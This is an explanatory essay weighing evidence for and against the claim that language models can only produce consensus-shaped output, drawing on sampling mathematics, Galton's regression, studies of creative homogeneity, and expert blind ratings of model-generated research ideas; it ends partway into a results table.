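# Evidence against the claim that language models can only produce consensus-shaped output

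## What the claim says and what would count against it

The regression-to-the-mean thesis is the claim that large language models can only produce output close to what most people or sources already say. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train them on very large collections of human writing, and many people infer that the output must be a kind of average of that writing. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, counts two popular forms of the claim as mistakes, that models "regress to the mean" and that they are "the average of the internet".

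If the thesis is right, there is little point in asking a model for a new research idea or a judgement on a disputed question, because the best it can return is a tidy statement of the majority view. But the usual wording combines separate claims about single answers, sets of answers, opinions and causes, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

### How a model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Given some text, a model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. This choice is usually partly random, so, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) points out, the same question can produce different answers.

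In pretraining, software feeds the model passages of text and compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the output, so that the actual token gets a higher probability next time. A model with no other training is called a base model. It continues text but does not behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers, then on human judgements about which answers are better, and often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A reasoning model has learned, usually through rewards for checkable answers, to write out extended working before it answers. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and does not add a removable filter on top. An assistant's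 probabilities therefore differ from those of its base model.

Software can draw the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, or it can always take the most probable one, which engineers call greedy decoding. A setting called temperature covers the range between the two, and other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw.

### What proponents argue and what they measured

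Proponents often start from the training objective. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that next-token prediction "favors high-probability continuations, smoothing over outliers, and reinforcing dominant patterns", regardless of any bias in the training data. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) extends the reasoning from style to content. It argues that broad emotions appear more often in the training text than any particular nuanced one, so the output tends towards stock emotions.

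Xie and Xie (2025), in *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (peer-reviewed version in press at the *Chinese Journal of Sociology*), put the argument in statistical terms and tested it twice. They first asked ChatGPT to predict the 2004 incomes of 6,041 Americans in a long-running survey. When the prompt included only age, race and gender, ChatGPT gave people with the same profile essentially the same figure, and its predictions varied far less than the real incomes. Adding occupation, and then income from five earlier years, brought the spread closer to the real one. In the second test, they had ChatGPT write its own versions of 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers, working from the subject alone, the title, a summary, or the full abstract. They then measured how similar in meaning the texts in each set were. Only the versions based on the full abstract came near the variety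 of the originals.

These results are real, but they establish only that short, generic prompts get similar answers. Xie and Xie asked for predictions of income, and good predictions vary less than actual incomes, whoever makes them. An economist who knew only people's age, race and gender would also be right to predict roughly the same income for everyone in a group that shared them. The comparison of abstracts has a similar problem, because the human authors had 2,000 different pieces of research to report, while ChatGPT was given only a subject. ChatGPT has also been through post-training, so neither test can isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

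In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) applied the thesis to advertising. They had six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shorten 1,045 advertising concepts by about 35, 70 and 95 per cent, then had the same models expand the shortest versions. They tracked which creative features survived in a sample of 25 ads. At the shortest length, slogans had an average survival score of 0.83 and brand cues 0.61, compared with 0.33 for metaphors and 0.28 for emotional touches. One concept, which used "tree people" to advertise car sensors, was reduced to the statement that car sensors detect what you can't see.

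The expanded ads used a more varied vocabulary than the originals but kept little of their meaning. On a similarity score where the original gets 1, the longest expansions scored between 0.22 and 0.29. When the researchers supplied three or four phrases from the original ad, the scores rose to between 0.30 and 0.43.

Much of what Keon and colleagues interpret as a drift towards mediocrity follows from the study's set-up. Anyone who has to cut an ad by 95 per cent will probably keep the product and drop the joke, and nobody could reconstruct the tree people from the sentence about car sensors. A brilliant new ad for car sensors could have scored as badly as a dull one, because the score measures distance from one particular human text, not closeness to the average one. The study also compares the models with the original ads, not with human copywriters working under the same instructions.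 Its better evidence is a count of phrases. "Whisper secrets" and "endless possibilities" recur across expanded ads for very different products, which is a fair sign of sameness across the set.

### Galton's regression is something else

Both papers take their central term from the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared the heights of about 930 adult children with those of their 205 sets of parents. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the male scale, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The population centred on 68¼ inches, and children's heights were, on average, two-thirds as far from that centre as their mid-parent heights. For example, if a couple's mid-parent height was three inches above the centre, their children averaged two inches above it.

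It is tempting to conclude that heights converge over the generations. They do not, and Galton explained why. Half the population lay within 1.7 inches of the centre, and half the children of similar mid-parents lay within 1.5 inches of their own group's average. Pairing people into couples halves the squared spread, regression multiplies it by two-thirds squared, and the differences among children of similar parents then put back what went missing:

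(2/3)² × 1.7²/2 + 1.5² ≈ 0.64 + 2.25 = 2.89 = 1.7²

The next generation therefore has as many very tall people as the last one, though most of them have less exceptionally tall parents. The effect also appears when going from children to parents. The mid-parent of an unusually tall man deviates from the mean, on average, only a third as much as he does, which would make no sense if some force were pulling each generation towards the middle.

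Leroy and Frongillo (2026) give a simpler case in *Time to Stop Focusing on Catch-Up Growth*. Two people measure the same 200 children within minutes of each other. Their lists differ slightly because of measurement error but have the same average and spread. Yet the 20 shortest children on the first list will average a little taller on the second, since some of them were in the bottom 20 only because their first measurement happened to come out low. This kind of regression appears when someone selects extreme cases on one measurement and then looks at another that correlates with it imperfectly.

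When a model favours its most probable answer, its output becomes less varied and moves towards the most common answer, which need not be an average. This differs from Galton's law of regression to the mean, where the effect appears when someone selects extreme cases and the overall spread doesn't shrink. Under Galton's law, striking ads would on average have come back duller, but enough plain ads would have come back striking to keep the number of striking ads the same.

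Galton's figures do help interpret the income test, though. Predictions of children's heights from mid-parent height vary less than the actual heights. Half the predictions fall within about 0.8 inches of the centre, compared with 1.7 inches for the actual heights. Xie and Xie compared predicted incomes with actual ones, so some of the shrinkage they found would occur even if the predictions were as good as the information allowed.

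### What training rewards

Whether training pushes a model towards an average depends on how the training scores errors. Suppose a program must guess one number, and the penalty is the square of its error. For a guess *c*, the expected penalty is the variance of the true values plus (mean − *c*)². Only the second term depends on the guess, so the mean minimises the penalty. If half of a group earns $20,000 and the other half earns $100,000, the best guess for a member's income is $60,000, which nobody in the group earns. If developers had trained language models to give one answer under this kind of penalty, there would be a strong case for the thesis.

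Pretraining uses log loss instead, also known as cross-entropy. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a question that people answer in three ways: 60 per cent say A, 30 per cent say B and 10 per cent say C. A model that gives these answers the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* pays, on average,

−(0.6 log *a* + 0.3 log *b* + 0.1 log *c*)

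Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Any other split adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a positive amount that measures the mismatch between the model's distribution and the actual one. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.90 for the exact match and about 1.02 for a split of 78/20/2. A model that gave A a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss the first time somebody said B. A model therefore minimises log loss by matching the whole spread of answers, including the minority ones.

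Both sides accept all of this. Xie and Xie themselves write that training fits the model to the observed distribution. In *Waste Not, Want Not*, de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) even treat the result as a nuisance, because models learn the full space of possible continuations and so their output varies too much for users who need consistency.

Output can narrow after the model has computed its probabilities, when software picks the answer. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

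| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Always taking the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |

C, the rarest answer, shrinks the most proportionally, to about a fifth of its former share, while B keeps about two-thirds. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect, and a temperature of 2 would give roughly 47/33/19.

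Developers have a reason to turn the temperature down. Suppose 60 per cent of people answer A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C, and a model is scored on how often it agrees with a randomly chosen person. A model that always answers A will agree 60 per cent of the time, while one that samples answers in those proportions will agree 46 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). If people judge a product on accuracy, this alone will move it towards the most common answer.

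A real answer also involves many picks. If each of 20 picks had the same 60/30/10 split, sampling at temperature 1 would choose the most likely option every time in only about one run in 27,000. Sampled text therefore usually differs from the most likely text, although much of the difference may be in wording rather than meaning.

Xie and Xie nonetheless call the loss of variance inevitable. Besides these decoding settings, they blame limited capacity, arguing that a finite model cannot represent the endless differences between individuals and so has to treat similar cases alike. But limited capacity doesn't make a loss of variance inevitable. The total variance of a quantity is the variance between group averages plus the average variance within groups. A model that cannot tell two people apart can still spread its answers as widely as such people actually differ, which moves variance from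 the first term to the second without changing the total. In the income test, ChatGPT instead gave everyone in a group nearly the same answer. A request for a best guess, a low temperature or post-training could each produce that, so a shortage of parameters isn't needed to explain it.

The worked example favours the models by assuming that they have learned the human split and kept it. Post-training can change the split before anyone adjusts the temperature, and researchers have measured a loss of variety during the training of the Olmo 3 models. Lin attributes bland output to "product choices", meaning low temperatures, uniform assistant prompts and post-training that pushes models towards generic phrasing. That is a fair reply to the claim that blandness is mathematically inevitable, though it is less useful to users, who can change the prompt but not the post-training.

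The thesis is also partly true in a way that arguments about sampling do not refute. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would be sensitive to how probable an answer is, even on tasks with one right answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. A bias towards common answers can therefore make a model answer wrongly, though GPT-4 still counted some of the 29-letter lists correctly.

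### Five versions of the thesis

To test the thesis, one has to say which of five claims is at stake.

The single-output version of the claim is that no model output both departs from the typical human answer and is good or true. One clear counterexample would refute it: an output that differs from what people usually say and is either rated highly by blind judges or confirmed by a proof or experiment. The counterexample must not rest on leakage, where the answer or a close hint of it was already in the training data or the prompt. It also matters who selected the output. Lin describes an exhibition for which the artist Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images and chose about 20. Twenty good pictures are enough to refute the claim, but they are very little evidence of what the system usually makes, and Miller deserves much of the credit for them.

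The diversity version of the claim is that a set of model outputs varies less than a comparable set of human outputs. One good answer cannot refute this, because a model might give the same excellent answer every time. Refuting it requires giving a model and people the same task and information, collecting the same number of answers from each, and finding that the model's answers are at least as varied. The answers must also be comparable in quality, since a very high temperature can increase variety by producing nonsense. Pooling answers from several models may not add much variety, given the evidence that different models give similar answers.

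In the stance version of the claim, models hedge and cannot argue or hold a definite position. This version would fail if a model took an assigned side, kept to it when people pushed back, and argued well enough to measurably change their minds. The assigned side should sometimes be the unpopular one, because otherwise the model could pass the test by confidently repeating the majority view. Passing would show that a model can maintain a position, but would not settle whether it has positions of its own.

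On the belief version of the claim, models cannot be right where expert consensus is wrong. A model would refute this by giving an answer that contradicts a documented expert view and later turns out to be correct. The experts' view must be on record beforehand, and the correct answer must not have reached the model through its training data. This is why later tests depend so much on the knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing is supposed to have entered that data. Log loss can't help refute this version, because if 99 experts in 100 are wrong, a base model that reproduces their answers faithfully will be wrong 99 times in 100.

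According to the necessity version, next-token prediction itself causes consensus-shaped output, whatever training comes after. The argument from log loss already counts against this, but either of two findings in actual models would refute it: a base model whose answers vary as much as human answers, or later training that reliably gives a model output far from the consensus. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that researchers at three American universities published in October 2025, provides suggestive evidence. VentureBeat reported that asking a model for five responses with their probabilities, "sampled from the full distribution", gets more varied output without retraining. If a change of prompt can bring out the less common answers, pretraining cannot have erased them. The diversity version could still be true of every assistant on the market, with post-training as the cause.

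### Rare, new, and right against the experts

Arguments about the thesis often treat three kinds of answer as one. The first is a rare answer, which few people give, like C in the example above. Sampling at temperature 1 produces C one time in ten, but being rare doesn't make it good.

A new answer is one that nobody has given before. New wording is very easy to produce. In the advertising study, at least 99 per cent of the four-word sequences in the longest expansions were absent from the original ads, yet the texts were still full of familiar phrases. Showing that an idea is new is much harder, because someone has to search the existing record and judge whether the same idea has already appeared in different words.

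A correct answer that experts reject counts against the claim because informed people considered the question and got it wrong. The answer doesn't have to be rare or new. The general public may believe it, or someone may have published it decades ago to no effect.

Two cases from Lin show how easily these can differ. AlphaGo, the Go program that played against Lee Sedol, is not a language model, but its Move 37 was highly effective even though a professional was judged extremely unlikely to play a move of that kind. FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that checks its proposals, found mathematical constructions that were new and correct. But a new construction need not contradict anything mathematicians believed, so FunSearch's results can count against the single-output version without counting against the belief version. Evidence against the belief version requires a case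 where the experts had committed themselves to the opposite answer.

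## Creative tasks on which different models give similar answers

The best evidence for the diversity version of the claim comes from requests that have no right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. Models that agree about the boiling point of water are correct, but correctness doesn't require them to write the same slogan. Researchers have therefore given many models open-ended requests and measured how much the answers differ.

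### One set of prompts, more than 70 models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models the same 100 prompts, adapted from real requests in WildChat, a public archive of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o sorted through 37,426 short English requests and picked out the 26,070 that allow many good answers. People then checked the 100 chosen for the test. Typical prompts ask for a short description of a range of slim iPhone cases, or a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1, with a common setting that removes the least likely tokens.

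The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the average score over those pairs measures how repetitive a model was on that prompt.

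In 79 per cent of model-prompt combinations, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and their iPhone blurbs shared phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

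Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models and looked at the 50 most similar answers for each prompt. These would all come from one model if every model had its own distinctive ideas, but on average they came from about eight. The study's main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". In a plot of the 1,250 answers, time is a river in one large group and a weaver in a smaller one.

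The study does not establish why the models give similar answers. Possible causes include shared training data and training on other models' output. The Olmo 3 models provide better evidence about which stage of training is responsible.

### What the scores should be compared with

Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them, so they will score higher than random pairs of answers, which usually respond to different prompts and score only 0.1 to 0.2. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme because it is being compared with those random pairs.

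Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original answers of 43 models to work out a fairer baseline. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity score of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method for telling ideas apart, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. That is two to three times the baseline rate. It is over a thousand times the rate for random pairs, of which about one in 2,000 scores above 0.8.

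Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the metaphors more simply, by having a language model label what each answer compares time to and counting the results. The river appeared in 90 per cent of the 2,150 original answers and in 80 per cent of 750 answers that they collected from 15 other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The weaver appeared in only 3 per cent of the original answers and 14 per cent of the others, so the second group in the plot was mostly an artefact of reducing the data to two dimensions. Some of the 15 models offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 answers that gave just one, 85 per cent used the river, so two picked at random would both use it about 72 per cent of the time.

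Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so that example overstates the evidence for the hivemind claim. But newer models still show the general pattern, with an average similarity within one model of 0.805 across all 12 topics.

The most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody assessed the quality of the answers.

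Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, mainly because Jiang and colleagues never collected human answers to the same prompts. This objection is fair, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a few hundred volunteers might do it as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human submissions.

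### Models and people on the same tests

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do have a human comparison, though on narrower tasks. They gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and based their main results on seven models from seven different companies. (The peer-reviewed version is Wenger and Kenett (2026), *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, in the journal *PNAS Nexus*; the figures here are from the preprint.)

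In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list up to ten uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a word such as "candle" and keep writing the next word that comes to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible.

Wenger and Kenett scored each participant's originality by measuring distances within that participant's own answer, for example between "fork" and the words of a proposed use. They measured variability as the distance between one participant's whole list and another's. Both scores are 1 minus a cosine, so a higher score means more originality or variability.

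| | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward Flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Divergent Association | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

On originality, the models won two tests narrowly and lost one. On variability, they lost all three by wide margins.

Some of the gap on the Alternative Uses Test comes from the set-up. The instructions specified "creative uses" for people but only "uses" for models. However, the gap remained when models received a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) calling for bold and original answers and promising $200 for the top score. This raised the models' variability from 0.46 to 0.58, well below the 0.74 for people. A system prompt calling for bland and soulless answers also raised it, to 0.49. On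 the other two tests, people and models had nearly the same instructions.

The form of the answers matters more, because sentence embeddings respond to style as well as content. Models could look alike just because they phrase their lists in the same way. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses, the models scored 0.71 and people 0.85. The gap fell from 0.28 to 0.14, but it was still large relative to the spread of the scores.

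The study's very small p-values deserve less weight because seven models make only 21 pairs per prompt, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The human data look more reliable. If some of the online volunteers had secretly used ChatGPT, people's answers would have looked less varied, which would have narrowed the gap between people and models. The volunteers' results were also broadly similar to those of earlier groups, who took the tests in person before chatbots were common.

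Using models from different companies doesn't seem to make the answers much more varied. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average variability of 0.441 on an expanded set of objects, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. Someone who asks several chatbots for a second opinion on a slogan may therefore get similar answers.

### Ten unrelated words

The largest comparison of models with people also used the Divergent Association Task. The score is the average distance in meaning between the ten nouns, taken over all 45 pairs, so "cat, justice, volcano" would score higher than "cat, dog, hamster". The distances come from word embeddings, which reflect how often words appear in similar contexts. The main reason to think the task measures creativity is that people who score high on it also tend to do better on other creativity tests.

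Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared scores from 100,000 people with 500 lists from each of a range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several leading models beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed the wider literature on divergent thinking and likewise found that models beat average people in most comparisons and that the best people beat the models.

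The top-half result has three limitations. At a high temperature, GPT-4's mean score was higher than 72 per cent of the human scores, so it also beat about two-fifths of the top half. The people in the top half were selected for their high scores on this test, so regression to the mean suggests they would do a little worse if they took it again, while the models' lists had no such selection. The study's newest models date from mid-2025, and more recent ones may do better. However, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters and found that extra size helps less and less.

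A more basic objection is that the test may not measure creativity in models. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) showed that two baselines with no creative ability outscore state-of-the-art models. The task rewards distance between words and ignores whether they suit any purpose, so random output can score well. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that models score higher with the task's instructions than when asked for any ten words, so the models weren't ignoring the instructions. But that doesn't make the score a measure of creativity.

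How often words recur across lists is the more useful result for the diversity version of the claim. "Microscope" appeared in 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60 per cent. GPT-4-turbo, a later release, put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists. The most common word among people was "car", which appeared in 1.4 per cent of their lists.

This compares one model answering 500 times with 100,000 people answering once each. A single person who had to do the task 500 times would presumably start repeating words too, so the figures only show that GPT-4 is more repetitive than a population. That comparison is the one that matters when many people put the same question to the same model. Raising the temperature reduced the repetition and raised the scores, so the settings caused some of the repetition.

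### Stories with a human beginning

*Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, challenges these findings most directly. It tests a claim by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argued that a model asked for a long story has to make thousands of choices the prompt leaves open, and makes them by averaging other writers' choices.

In a conventional first comparison, four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote stories from 100 prompts on a Reddit writing forum, each with up to ten human stories. The human stories scored higher on every measure of style and also differed more in meaning.

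Ghods and colleagues then took 100 complete short stories from another forum, gave the models the first half of each and asked them to finish it. The embedding scores of the models' texts overlapped completely with those of the human texts. Summaries of the plots showed no reliable difference either, and on one measure of style the models' texts varied more than the human ones. Supplying 30 or 70 per cent of each story instead of half made little difference. The researchers concluded that models have a "cold-start problem", which disappears once the models have some context.

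The design of Ghods and colleagues' study doesn't support its title. In the first experiment, several people and a model answered the same prompt. In the second, each model received 100 story openings, each written by a different person. A model that only stayed on topic would produce 100 different endings, since one story might be about a lighthouse and the next about a divorce. Much of the variety the study measured could therefore have come from the human openings. A fair test would have compared human and model endings to the same opening.

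The scores would also have missed the ends of many texts, because the stories ran from 500 to 2,000 words, but one of the embedding models cuts off text after 256 tokens and the others after 512. Even with the extra context, the models' stories leaned more towards the positive than the human stories, about 30 per cent of which had a negative emotional tone.

Ghods and colleagues acknowledge much of this. A note on the paper describes it as a provocatively written class project that was not peer reviewed, and whose results are "more indicative of flaws with metrics" than of any general finding. The researchers also report that giving models a source of randomness worked as well as giving them human text. That would be better evidence against the diversity version, because random words contain no human-written plot. But their planned future work still includes testing whether random words are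 enough without the start of a story.

Their experiments do support that models' answers are much more similar when the prompt contains little. Xie and Xie's test with scientific abstracts suggested the same. A novelist who pastes in half a chapter is less likely to get similar answers from different models than someone who types "write me a story".

### A creative answer from a narrow set

A model's answers can each score as creative even when they are similar to one another. The Divergent Association Task scores a list of ten words by how far apart the words are in meaning, whereas variety depends on how much the lists differ from each other. A model that returned the same ten unrelated words every time would score very well on the task but have zero variety.

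Chen and Ding (2023) reported in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for a list of unrelated nouns. They used greedy decoding, which should return the same list every time.

The pattern also holds for whole texts. Ghods and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write eight-sentence stories, some with ideas from a language model and some without. Readers rated the stories written with help as more creative and better written, but those stories were also more alike. Although each writer may well have received a better idea than they would have had alone, the others received similar ones, and no writer could notice this from a single story. Experts who rate research ideas one at a time can't notice this kind of similarity either.

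*IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to push models away from obvious solutions. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered together and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

However, models' answers can be similar to one another without being typical of what people say. The most common word in people's lists was "car", at 1.4 per cent, so "microscope" appeared in at most 1.4 per cent of them, yet GPT-4 used it in 70 per cent of its own lists. When models compare time to a river, they repeat a comparison that people have made for more than two thousand years. Both examples show low variety, but only the river comparison fits the wider claim that models return what most people already say.

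## Research ideas that experts rated as more novel than human ones

A model that gives predictable answers to simple prompts, such as comparing time to a river, might still have an original idea when asked a harder question. Research proposals are a useful test because specialists can judge whether an idea is new to their field and likely to work. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) was the first large blind comparison, and its reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. When the same team had people carry out some of the ideas, the model's lead disappeared.

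### How the researchers and the model produced their ideas

Si and colleagues recruited specialists in natural language processing at conferences and through Slack and Twitter. Each needed to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Forty-nine people wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them. Twenty-four did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. The writers were mostly PhD students and had an average of 12 papers each. Of the reviewers, 72 had already reviewed for major AI conferences or journals.

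Every idea had to be about prompting, or finding better ways to word or structure requests to a language model. Prompting projects are cheap, so other researchers could carry them out later. Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors or writing better code, and the model then had to produce an idea on the same topic, so neither side could score higher just by choosing more exciting subjects. The writers had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average. They earned $300 each, with a further $1,000 for the five best-rated ideas.

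The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. It worked inside a program that first collected up to 120 related papers on each topic. Claude then wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, half of them with some of these papers in the prompt. The program discarded near-duplicates, and Claude expanded the remaining ideas, about 200 per topic, into full proposals.

The last step was to rank the proposals. Claude was poor at predicting a paper's score but better at comparing two papers. Given one accepted and one rejected submission to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, it picked the accepted one 71.4 per cent of the time. Claude therefore compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, with each proposal matched against one with a similar score, as in a Swiss chess tournament. The top-ranked proposals went to the reviewers. Si also picked the best proposals himself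 to make a second set of 49 model ideas, 17 of which Claude had also chosen.

The people and the model filled in the same template, with sections for a problem, a motivation, a method, a detailed experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the model's were right half the time, no better than guessing. The model's proposals were still longer after the rewriting, averaging 1,186 words to the human ones' 902, and the extra detail may have impressed the reviewers.

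### The scores

Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five measures and gave written reasons. They could search for related work, and in 80 of the 298 reviews they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new. These are the averages over all reviews:

| | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by Claude | Model ideas, chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
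| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, a 5 ("somewhat novel") meant that an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, a 6 meant that it probably differed enough, and an 8 meant that it was clearly novel. The average model idea was therefore nearly novel enough for a new paper, the average human idea was just below "somewhat novel", and neither was close to a breakthrough.

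Several reviews of one idea are not independent pieces of evidence, and some reviewers are more generous than others. Si and colleagues therefore tested the difference in novelty in three ways, each time correcting for the number of comparisons:

- With each review as a data point, the model's ideas led by 0.80 (p < 0.01).
- With each idea's average as a data point, they led by 0.76 (5.62 against 4.86, p = 0.03).
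- Within individual reviewers, who each scored both kinds of idea, they led by 0.94 (p < 0.01).

The model ideas' lead in novelty held in all three tests and for the ideas that Si chose. The lead is moderate. If the ideas' average scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen model idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human one about two times in three.

The model's ideas scored only 0.27 points lower on feasibility than the human ones, and the difference was not significant in any of the tests, as the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) correctly reports. They still have a reputation for being less feasible, partly because the abstract describes them as "slightly weaker on feasibility", which *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a study of economics research, repeats. The reviewers' comments show more clearly what was wrong with the model's proposals.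 Many were vague about how a step would work, used unsuitable datasets or assumed that a model could reliably spot its own errors. Reviewers found the human ideas better grounded in existing research but often incremental.

### How far the reviewers agreed

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of all the ideas, then checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0 per cent of the time at the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9 per cent at ICLR 2024. The 56.1 per cent figure is for ranking ideas in general, so agreement on novelty alone may have been higher or lower.

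Low agreement among reviewers does not undermine the average difference in novelty, because random disagreement affects human and model ideas alike and largely cancels out over a hundred reviews. Individual scores are less precise, so a single idea is a weaker counterexample to the thesis than the average is. The model's highest-rated idea averaged 8.33 for novelty, compared with 7.00 for the best human one. But each idea had only two to four reviewers, so regression to the mean suggests that a new panel would rate the model's top idea lower.

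Averaging scores across more reviewers does not remove mistakes that the reviewers share. One of the model's early ideas, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", prompts a model to imagine several experts who each give an answer and a confidence level. The quantum physics adds nothing to the method, which amounts to asking for several answers and seeing how much they differ. If reviewers in general tend to mistake an unusual analogy for an unusual method, the model's average novelty score goes up.

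### The quality of the human ideas

The human writers did not submit their best ideas. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they had come up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their submitted idea in about the top 43 per cent of all the ideas they had worked on. They had also agreed that anyone who later carried out an idea could take ownership of the project, which gave them a reason to keep their best ideas for themselves.

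The study therefore compared a typical idea from each researcher with the best of a very large number of ideas from the model. It does not establish that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more original than the researchers at their best. Si and colleagues recognised this and planned a second study comparing the model's ideas with papers accepted at a later conference.

A typical expert idea is still a reasonable baseline for testing the regression-to-the-mean thesis. Most researchers also fail to match the best ideas of the best people, and ideas that specialists think up in an afternoon are a fair sample of ordinary expert thinking. If the thesis were true, the model's proposals should have looked at least as conventional as the specialists' ideas.

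### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

An idea can look original because it obviously won't work and nobody has bothered to try it. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Participants named their preferred topics, and the team randomly assigned each of them a human or model idea from those topics without saying which it was. Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method.

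Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with model ideas. One project ended because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the other dropouts left for personal reasons. The participants spent 103 hours on average. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing whose ideas they were, with four or five reviews for each project. These are the scores of the same 43 ideas before and after:

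| | Human, before | Human, after | Model, before | Model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
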